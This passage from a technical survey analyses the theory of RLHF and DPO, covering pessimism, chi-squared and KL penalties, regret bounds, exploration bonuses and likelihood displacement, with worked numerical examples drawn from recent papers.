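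The regret depends only on the uncertainty about responses that the comparison policy generates. The reward estimate for an unlabelled response may be very wrong, but the lower estimate of its reward is poor, so the learned policy avoids it.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a guarantee of this kind for RLHF with a linear reward, measuring regret on true reward alone. With a linear reward, fitting the reward model is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey for statisticians. The regression's uncertainty shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Llama 7B has 4,096 features, so reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 takes about 410,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

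The pessimistic policy's choice also depends on where we set the arbitrary zero point of the scores. In the two-response example, if we fix A's score at zero, B has the wide interval and the policy chooses A, but if we fix B's score at zero, A has the wide interval and the policy chooses B. We therefore have to set the zero point at something the data cover well, such as the average score over labelled responses.

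L is hard to compute in practice. Wu and colleagues note that building confidence bounds is usually infeasible outside simple settings such as linear rewards. A linear reward on fixed features probably also describes a reward model poorly if the model's features change during training.

### Why KL is too weak offline

A chi-squared penalty provides pessimism without confidence bounds for individual responses. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, and let C(π) be the average coverage coefficient, 1 + χ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, as in the guarantee for correlated proxies, the reward model misjudges the mean reward of any policy by at most e · √C(π). For any β > 0,

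e · √C(π) ≤ (β/2) · C(π) + e²/(2β)

Subtracting (β/2) · C(π) from the predicted reward therefore gives a lower estimate of true reward, apart from a constant. If π̂ maximises this estimate, the argument for pessimism gives

E_c[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ e · √C(π_c) + (β/2) · C(π_c) + e²/(2β)

With β = e/√C(π_c), the right side is 2e · √C(π_c). This bound is on true reward and requires coverage of only the comparison policy. Because e typically shrinks as 1/√n, the regret does too.

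The argument fails for KL divergence because a KL penalty still lets the policy exploit a rare mistake, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example. Suppose the reference model writes a bad response once in 10,000 draws. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons drawn from that model has an 82% chance of missing the response. Suppose also that the reward model scores the response half a point above the others, though it is half a point worse. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 lets the response's probability rise to 69%. A chi-squared penalty of (β/2) · χ² with the same β lets it rise only to 0.11%, because the ratio π/π_ref then grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

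Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak for learning from a fixed dataset and that chi-squared divergence suffices. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, combines the two penalties with one small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm.

A chi-squared penalty restrains rare good responses as strongly as rare bad ones. The logarithm of C(π) is at least the KL divergence from the reference model, so C is at least 148 for a comparison policy 5 nats away. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 against that policy requires a root-mean-square error below about 0.004. In the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared and KL penalties performed about equally well, so the theory favours chi-squared more clearly than that test does.

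### Faster rates from the penalty

Without a penalty, regret on true reward generally shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. The KL-penalised objective allows a rate of 1/n. The key inequality, which Wu and colleagues take from *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), is

regret on J ≤ (1/β) · E[ (r̂ − r)² ]

where r̂ is the learned reward. The average is over the tilted distribution for some reward between r̂ and r. The square appears because J is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the reward moves the policy a little and costs even less. Squared error shrinks as 1/n, and the regret follows.

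By contrast, a policy that picks the highest score can lose up to twice the largest error, by choosing a response scored too high over one scored too low. If no score is off by more than 0.1, the loss can reach 0.2 without a penalty, while at β = 1 the loss on J is at most 0.01. The squared bound is tighter than the ordinary one only if the largest error is below 2β, so at β = 0.01 the reward model has to be accurate to within 0.02 to keep this advantage.

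Two papers from 2025 extended the result. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* showed that a learner collecting its own data can keep total regret over T rounds proportional to log T by adding a bonus for uncertain responses. The standard theory without a penalty gives √T. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* proved that a pessimistic method achieves the 1/n rate on a fixed dataset with single-policy coverage. These fast rates concern J, so they don't contradict the slower rates known for ordinary reinforcement learning.

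A small regret on J only loosely constrains the policy's behaviour. At β = 0.1, a regret of 0.01 means a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from π*. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by KL divergence, then allows up to 22% of the policy's probability to be on different responses. The average reference likelihood could differ by even more, since log-probabilities have no lower limit.

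It is possible to convert a guarantee on J into one on true reward, at a price. If the regret on J is at most ε, then for any comparison policy π_c

E_c[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε + β · KL(π_c ‖ π_ref)

Making the last term small requires a small β, which makes the first term harder to control.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues show that a learner can achieve the fast rates without pessimism or a bonus for uncertain responses. In each round of their online algorithm, the learner draws one response to a prompt from the current policy and another from the reference model, and a labeller picks the better one. The learner then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and takes the exact optimum for that reward as its next policy. They call this greedy sampling because it treats the fitted reward as correct.

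A greedy learner always picks the option with the highest score, so if a few unlucky labels make a good option look bad, the learner normally never tries it again. The KL penalty prevents this. With rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference model. Every response that the reference model can write therefore keeps some chance of appearing, and a wrong score eventually gets corrected.

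For N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true reward, the total regret on J is at most proportional to

exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ)

where d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. For a fixed dataset, greedy sampling reaches a regret of ε on J once the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

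Here C is the coverage coefficient of the reference model. It equals 1 if the labelled pairs come from the reference model and C is computed from the distribution that generated the data. Wu and colleagues instead define C with the empirical distribution of the dataset, which would make it infinite unless the dataset contained every response the reference model can produce.

The formula gives the following requirements for a million candidate reward functions, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The last column shows how far the penalty may reduce true reward below that of a comparison policy 2 nats from the reference model.

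| β | Largest factor by which a response can gain probability | Comparisons required | Possible cost of the penalty in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 million | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 3 billion | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 130 trillion | 0.2 |

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first two rows guarantee nothing about true reward. In the last two, the number of comparisons is impractically large. The guarantee is therefore informative about J when the penalty is strong and the policy barely changes, but it provides little information about true reward at any β.

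Wu and colleagues ask whether the exponential factor is necessary, and a simple case suggests that some exponential factor is. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference model generates the good one with probability exp(−1/β). The optimal policy generates it about half the time, but a learner that starts from the reference model needs about exp(1/β) draws to sample it once. At β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws for one prompt, unless the reward model can estimate the response's quality from other examples.

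Their simulations don't test this regime. They used six fixed actions, random five-dimensional contexts and β = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than methods with exploration bonuses, but its regret grew at about the same rate.

The same paper drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and allows any probability that one response beats another, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There is then no single reward to maximise, so the target is the equilibrium of a game between two KL-penalised policies, each scored on how often its responses beat the other's. This equilibrium is again a tilted distribution, with the tilt set by a response's chance of beating the equilibrium policy instead of by its reward, so the argument about bounded ratios still works. But the guarantee is weaker, and at β = 1 it requires about 790 times as many comparisons.

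Finite classes and realisability are both awkward assumptions for language models. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 112 billion functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any realistic dataset. Wu and colleagues point out that covering numbers, which count functions only up to a chosen precision, can replace N. But the bound is useful only if the covering number is far smaller than N.

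### Learning only the best response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies nearly the same greedy procedure but does not require the learner to recover all of π*. It uses temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward lost by taking the response that the fitted reward model ranks first. This measures only true reward and ignores the probabilities the policy gives to every other response.

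Under this measure, total regret online stays below a constant however long training lasts, and regret from a fixed dataset falls exponentially in n. Both results assume that, for every prompt and every candidate reward function, the best response's reward exceeds that of every other response by at least a fixed margin. Small errors in the fitted reward then cannot change which response ranks first, so regret is exactly zero once the fit is good enough. The chance that the fit is still too poor shrinks exponentially.

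The assumption is hard to accept for text. Replacing one word with a synonym usually has little effect on an answer's quality, so the best response is seldom much better than every alternative. Kang replies that people may not reliably distinguish responses that are almost equally good. That makes near-ties harmless in practice, but the proof still does not cover them.

The constants also matter. In the offline theorem, the exponent per comparison is γ²/[128 · (log 2 + 2B)²], where B bounds the size of the rewards and γ is the smallest increase in average fitting loss among reward functions that pick wrong winners. With B = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 9 million comparisons. For online training, the exponent is also multiplied by exp(−8/β), so the exponential dependence on 1/β remains, in a constant that does not depend on T.

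Kang's simulation also used six actions and five-dimensional contexts. His program searched through random problems until it found one where the best action always led by at least 0.2, which was the 47th, with a smallest lead of 0.27. Online regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, for values of β from 1/3 to 1. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a 1/n curve, with R² on a log scale of 0.88 against 0.66. Kang acknowledges that the class of reward functions he fitted violates his gap assumption, since it includes one that scores every action equally. The simulation suggests that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when its assumptions fail, at least in a small problem.

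Nobody can search all possible texts for the one that a chatbot's reward model scores highest. Best-of-n approximates that search, but increasing n also selects for errors in the reward model. In Kang's setting, realisability and large enough samples remove those errors, but they can persist in a real reward model.

### Exploration bonuses that change nothing

If greedy sampling takes exponentially long to find rare good responses, one remedy is to encourage the policy to try them. This is called optimism, the opposite of pessimism, because the learner treats an uncertain option as if it were good. Several RLHF methods add a bonus to the reward model's training objective that grows with the highest achievable value of J under that model.

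Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. For example, adding 5 to every score for a prompt raises the best achievable value of J by 5 but changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the policy. Training the reward model can therefore increase the bonus by any amount without making any unexplored response more likely. For some other divergences, including forward KL, the bonus is worse, because it pulls the policy back towards responses that the reference model already produces often.

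The result applies to the bonus in its original theoretical form, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that working versions differ. If a developer fixes the zero point by requiring a set of calibration responses to have an average score of zero, the bonus becomes −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. The bonus then has an effect, because it favours policies that move probability away from the calibration responses.

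Li and colleagues propose bonuses that directly favour policies giving less probability to the reference model's usual responses. They prove that these bonuses push hardest where the reference model rarely samples, but this is a condition on derivatives and does not bound regret. When such a bonus works, it steers data collection towards responses with low reference likelihood, and the trained policies in their experiments did sample more of these responses.

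The tests used three rounds of training, with a separate reward model in place of human labellers. On a Mistral model, win rates against the starting model were 78.4% with DPO and between 79.7% and 81.0% with the new bonuses. Earlier bonus methods, with changes to make them work in practice, scored between 77.6% and 79.7%. Without those changes, the bonus gave exactly the same results as DPO, as the theorem predicts.

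The gains were larger where exploration should matter most. Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems it had failed to solve in two attempts. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 23% with DPO to between 28% and 29%. A program checked these answers, so the experiment is better evidence about finding rare correct solutions than about learning human preferences.

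### Generalisation to new prompts

Two analyses from early 2026 consider errors that come from training or evaluating on a limited set of prompts.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features and that the learner can observe this reward. They prove that regret on J shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of prompts, so the result does not concern errors from human comparisons.

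The proof relies on the unusual form of the training objective's gradient. When the reward is linear and the policy is a tilted distribution with parameters θ, this gradient is V(θ) · (θ* − θ), where θ* is the vector of true parameters and V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the response features, averaged over the training prompts. The same θ* is optimal for every prompt, so prompts never pull the parameters in conflicting directions. If the training prompts vary enough to make V(θ) invertible, the gradient is zero only at θ*, and training to the optimum recovers the true parameters exactly.

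With fewer prompts, the bound depends on the assumption that only a small part of a new response's features, at most proportional to 1/n, lies outside the directions seen in training. This is doubtful when users ask a new kind of question, and it leaves out much of the difficulty of generalising. The paper also assumes that the feature vectors of a prompt's possible responses are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more responses than features. Its simulations, with 24 and 32 features, matched the predicted rate.

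In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) make fewer assumptions about the reward. Instead of regret, they bound the gap between a policy's measured score on the penalised objective and its value on J with the true reward. A small gap means that developers can trust the measured score, even if the policy itself is poor.

The measured score uses n prompts, K responses per prompt and a learned reward. It also clips each log-ratio between the policy and the reference model to lie between −τ and τ, because rare extreme ratios would make the average unstable. The gap is at most the sum of three terms:

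- (1 + 2βτ) · [ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ], for the limited sample
- e · √C(π), for errors in the reward model on the policy's own responses
- β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratios

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with four responses each, β is 0.05, τ is 10 and δ is 0.05. The sampling term is then 0.14. If the policy is 2 nats from the distribution that produced the reward model's data, and its log-ratios are normally distributed, √C is 7.4. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 contributes 0.74, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Collecting more prompts would reduce only the sampling term. To reduce the reward model's contribution, developers would need a more accurate reward model or labels on responses closer to those the policy now generates.

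The bound also implies that the best threshold clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the bracketed part of the sampling term. This fraction is 14% in this example and falls as the sample grows. Using the same evaluation data to choose among checkpoints makes the measurement only mildly less reliable. With 100 checkpoints, the sampling term rises by about half.

These terms are only partly measurable. As Tang and colleagues note, computing e requires comparing the learned reward with the true one, which pairwise labels do not reveal. The coverage term C(π) must also be finite, so every response the policy can write must have had some chance of appearing in the reward model's data. Language models usually meet this condition formally because they give every token some probability, but C(π) can still be too large for the bound to be informative.

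## Reinforcement learning compared with likelihood-based training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO has the same solution as RLHF if the policy and the reward model can represent the same things and training is exact. In practice, methods that sample from the policy during training have usually done better. Researchers have traced the difference to responses missing from the data, to limits on what each network can represent, and to how hard each network's task is to learn. DPO can also make the answers people preferred less probable, so some methods add a term that raises the likelihood of those answers.

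### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for text, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, then

P(w preferred to l) = σ( β log[ π*(w) / π_ref(w) ] − β log[ π*(l) / π_ref(l) ] )

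where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the policy being trained in place of π* and minimise the average of −log P over the recorded choices. This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward.

In the earlier three-answer example, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal probabilities at β = 1 were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Dividing each probability by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards minus log Z. With enough comparisons from labellers who choose according to those rewards, DPO would therefore arrive at the same three probabilities.

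For each pair of a preferred response w and a rejected response l, a DPO step raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l) in proportion to σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)), where r̂ is the reward implied by the policy. This factor is close to 1 when r̂ is much higher for l and close to 0 when it is much higher for w. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could produce degenerate text.

They also prove that any reward function can be written in the form β log(π/π_ref), after subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt. An unrestricted policy can therefore fit the comparisons as well as any reward model can. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a similar equivalence for networks that can represent only some policies, provided the reward model can represent exactly the matching rewards. The reason is short. If the best-fitting reward is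 r̂ = β log(π̂/π_ref) for some policy π̂, the RLHF objective becomes

E[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π̂)

which is largest when π = π̂. RLHF then returns the policy that DPO would have found directly. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage, but if several policies fit the comparisons equally well, the two methods may still settle on different ones.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Several later comparisons reviewed by Swamy and colleagues favoured online methods, which train on responses from the current policy.

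### Responses missing from the data

DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on labelled responses, whereas PPO computes its KL penalty on responses the policy generates, so PPO can detect drift towards text that nobody labelled.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can fail even when its implied rewards are almost correct on the responses that the reference model covers. In its example there are three responses, one of which the reference model never writes. If β is 0.1 and DPO's implied rewards for the other two are both too low by 0.01, each of those two has about 90% of the probability it should have, and the remaining 10% goes to the third. The mean squared error on the covered responses is only 0.0001, yet the KL divergence is infinite and the objective J is minus infinity. RLHF with a bounded reward model avoids this, because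 its optimum gives the third response no probability.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO's regret on J is at most proportional to the reward error times a global coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of π/π_ref for any policy and any response. For RLHF, the coefficient covers only policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, because the RLHF policy stays within that limit if the learned rewards lie between −R and R.

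This difference is smaller than it seems because a real language model gives every response some probability. For a 100-token response with a reference probability of exp(−100), the global coefficient is more than 10⁴³. A policy only 5 nats from the reference model can write that response about 5% of the time, so the local coefficient is only about 20 times smaller. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local coefficient can be very large. Bounded rewards protect RLHF more than the theorem suggests because they also limit how much more probable the exact optimum can make any response, whereas DPO's implied rewards are unbounded.

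Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and computes it on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. Training then again uses the likelihood that the reference model assigns to the policy's own responses. They trained Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
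|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model and had a higher win rate, as the coverage explanation predicts. But its win rate was still lower than PPO's, and Song and colleagues concede that coverage may not explain the full benefit of online training. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

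### Limits on what the networks can represent

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the regret of RLHF and DPO on true reward after n comparisons. It assumes that rewards are linear in d_R features and that policies' log-probabilities are linear in d_P features before normalisation. If both the reward model and the policy model can represent the right answer, both methods have regret of about β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model, plus a term that shrinks with n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

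With 100,000 comparisons and 1,000 features in each model, RLHF's extra loss is 0.1. DPO's is also 0.1 at β = 0.1, but it rises to 1 at β = 0.01. If the policy needs 10,000 features, DPO's extra loss is ten times larger and RLHF's stays the same, so RLHF has the advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy.

If the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an error that more data won't remove. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid such a constant error by reducing β as the amount of data grows. DPO's remaining error is β · KL(π̃ ‖ π*), where π̃ is the best policy the network can represent. By the identity for J, this is how far π̃ falls short of the optimum. Reducing β therefore helps only if the network can represent policies that are nearly optimal for the true reward.

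*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with unlimited data and exact training, and evaluates each policy by J, computed with the true reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
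| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two model classes match; otherwise either can win |

A small example shows how a limited policy hurts DPO. Suppose three responses are equally probable under the reference model, their true rewards are 0, 1 and −10, and β is 1. The policy can't distinguish the last two responses, so it must give them equal probability. A reward model with enough data learns all three rewards. Because the last two average −4.5, the best available policy gives the first response a probability of 98%.

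DPO instead fits the policy to how often each response wins. The second response beats the first 73% of the time and the third almost never does, so together they win 37% of their comparisons with the first. DPO's policy therefore gives the first response only 46% of the probability, and its mean true reward is −2.4, compared with −0.1 for RLHF. RLHF's advantage here depends on plentiful data. The third response beats the first only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a reward model would need thousands of comparisons to learn how bad the third response is.

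Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's responses. It does not always close the gap with RLHF when only the policy class is too limited. But it can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes match and neither contains the right answer, because the new comparisons show where the current policy goes wrong.

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if both networks can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most about √(k log d / n). For 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 100,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows, so in this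 example the bounds no longer show an advantage for RLHF beyond about a million comparisons.

It is unclear which of these cases describes real systems. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. The reward model might be the weaker of the two because it is smaller, but scoring an answer may take less capacity than writing one.

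### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF should ever do better than DPO. RLHF's reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that going through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

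They tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss for both methods so that only the training pairs differed. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. Both methods started from the same supervised model, and online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the human data.

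Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before proposing their own. One is that responses from the current policy are inherently more useful for training. They reply that the reward model's labels on these responses add no information to the original comparisons, and that in principle one could compute the optimal policy for a reward model without sampling. Sampling is therefore not logically necessary, but it could still make the optimum easier to find with limited computation.

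Another explanation, from Song and colleagues, is that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But Swamy and colleagues found a gap even when online and offline training used the same penalty. They also point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap in earlier work, and that some offline methods do well without a reference model.

Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples don't make optimisation easier. To test whether reward models benefit from more varied data, Swamy and colleagues generated all the comparisons from the supervised model alone. Online training from the supervised model then only matched offline DPO, but a round of online training still improved the DPO policy.

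The fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better to new responses, had more support. On held-out comparisons, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than one that added up token log-probabilities, and the reward implied by DPO was the least accurate. The three ranked in the same order when used for best-of-n selection with large n. But all three started from the same network and were trained on the same data, so it is unclear why one type learns better.

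Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a finished summary is simpler than writing one. An optimal policy's probability for the next token depends on the rewards of every text that could follow, whereas a reward model only has to score a finished text. Similarly, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to go at every junction. If training favours simple functions, the reward model can learn to judge summaries from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under a realisability assumption, this gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to those policies.

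Their explanation predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is no easier than generating. They first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes writing easier, and online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They then made judging harder by scoring each summary on its overlap with a human-written one. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement there either, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room for improvement. On ordinary summaries, much smaller reward models were nearly as good as full-sized ones at best-of-n selection, which supports the idea that judging is simple.

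These tests fit the explanation but do not isolate it. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers them much better, and the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. The test with varied data is also limited because online training on top of the DPO policy used that policy as the new reference model, so the policy could move further in total than a single round would allow. Swamy and colleagues accept that they have not conclusively ruled out the rival explanations. They predict a larger advantage for online training on tasks that require long-range planning.

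### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

A DPO step raises the network's score for the preferred response and lowers its score for the rejected one. If each response's score were independent, this would always make the preferred response more probable. But responses in a language model share parameters, so the step also changes the scores of responses that nobody compared.

Suppose three responses have feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. People prefer the second response to the first. DPO moves the feature weights in the direction (−½, ½), so the first score falls, the second stays the same and the third rises. When the first score has fallen by 1 and the third has risen by 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The policy now favours the second response over the first, as people do, but the second response's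 probability has dropped from 33% to 24%.

Whether this drop is a fault depends on how good the third response is. Song and colleagues use the same features to argue that the drop can be desirable. As printed, their example gives a labelled response the highest reward, but swapping its two reward weights produces the intended case, with true rewards of 1 for the dispreferred response, 5.5 for the preferred response and 10 for the unlabelled third response. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum then assigns 1.1% to the preferred response and 98.9% to the third, so RLHF would lower the preferred response's probability just as DPO does.

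In a simulation with 100 responses and shared features, both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while lowering that of preferred responses. With 500 responses that shared no features, DPO still moved probability to unlabelled responses, but without any information about which of them were good.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop "likelihood displacement". It describes the displacement as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning. The paper finds that catastrophic displacement can occur even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected responses lost likelihood on test data as well as during training.

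In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trace part of the problem to the loss itself. Adding the same number to log π(w) and log π(l) leaves the DPO loss unchanged, which they call likelihood underdetermination. For example, at β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 before training to 0.489 whenever the ratio π(w)/π(l) grows 100-fold, even if both probabilities fall.

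| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Outcome 1 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.192 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

RLHF scores the other responses with its reward model, and the scores determine which of such outcomes occurs. The outcome is good only if the scores are right.

Guo and colleagues show that, averaged over all possible pairs, the DPO loss splits into two parts. The first is −β · E_μ[s(y) · log π(y)], where μ is the distribution the responses come from and s(y) is the chance that y beats a random response from μ, minus one half. This part raises the probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second part keeps the policy near the reference model by penalising any difference between the implied rewards of two responses. It does not depend on preferences, so one could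 also compute it for unlabelled responses. Ordinary DPO computes it only for labelled pairs, so the total probability of those pairs can drift.

If the second part covers every response, then at the optimum the ratio π/π_ref equals some constant C for all unlabelled responses. It is above C for labelled responses that win more than they lose, and below C for those that lose more. This removes the arbitrary shift, but C need not be 1, so a preferred response can still become less probable than at the start. The result also assumes the policy can represent any distribution, so it does not rule out side effects from shared parameters.

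Computing the second part for every possible text is impossible, so Guo and colleagues treat all unlabelled responses as one large response, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. They prove that this gives the labelled responses the same optimal probabilities as the full calculation. In their experiments, the method reduced the drop in likelihood and performed at least as well as DPO. However, it does not control how probability is divided among the unlabelled responses, which determines whether likelihood displacement is benign.

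### Adding a likelihood term

One way to stop a policy from losing probability on particular text is to reward that probability directly. Ouyang and colleagues did this for pretraining text in PPO-ptx, which maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_pretrain[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage from the pretraining data and γ is the weight on the new term. Setting γ to zero gives the ordinary RLHF objective.

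The added pretraining term did not fully reverse the benchmark losses from plain PPO. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, but still scored lower on translation and on the reading-comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. Raising the KL coefficient β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining term also acts on other kinds of text.

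Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrive at a different likelihood term by starting from pessimism about poorly covered responses. The policy tries to maximise the following quantity, while an adversary chooses the reward function r to minimise it:

η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r)

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons, and "base" is a distribution of well-covered responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The adversary tries to lower the scores of the responses the policy favours. Lowering a score that the data support increases L(r), so the adversary gains little from it. But if the data contain little evidence about a response, the adversary can lower its score with almost no increase in L(r), and the policy learns to avoid that response.

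Suppose the order of the two choices doesn't matter. For a given r, the best policy is then the tilted distribution, and the adversary is left to minimise η · E_base[β log Z − r] + L(r). Replacing r − β log Z with β log(π/π_ref), as in the derivation of DPO, and dropping a constant gives

DPO loss − ηβ · E_base[ log π(y) ]

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the base responses. Adding this loss therefore has the same effect as training against an adversarial reward. Changing β in DPO only rescales the gradient for each example, whereas adding the loss also changes the gradient's direction.

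For the adversarial method, Liu and colleagues prove that regret on true reward shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons, as long as the data cover the comparison policy. The constant in this bound grows rapidly with the range of rewards. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 takes about 3 million comparisons when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient is 1, the comparison policy is 5 nats from the reference model, and the log covering number of the reward class, including the confidence term, is 100.

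The proof that the demonstration loss is equivalent requires a further condition on the reward class. A convex class, such as linear rewards, satisfies it, but neural networks generally do not form a convex class. Liu and colleagues' method did better than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks when tested on two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, so the loss can help even where the equivalence is unproven.

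They illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is split between a and c. A model trained with DPO can therefore produce the unlabelled response c half the time, even if c is the worst of the three. Adding −log π(a) to the loss moves all the probability to a. But the added term would do the same if c were the best response, so it also prevents the useful kind of generalisation that Song and colleagues describe.

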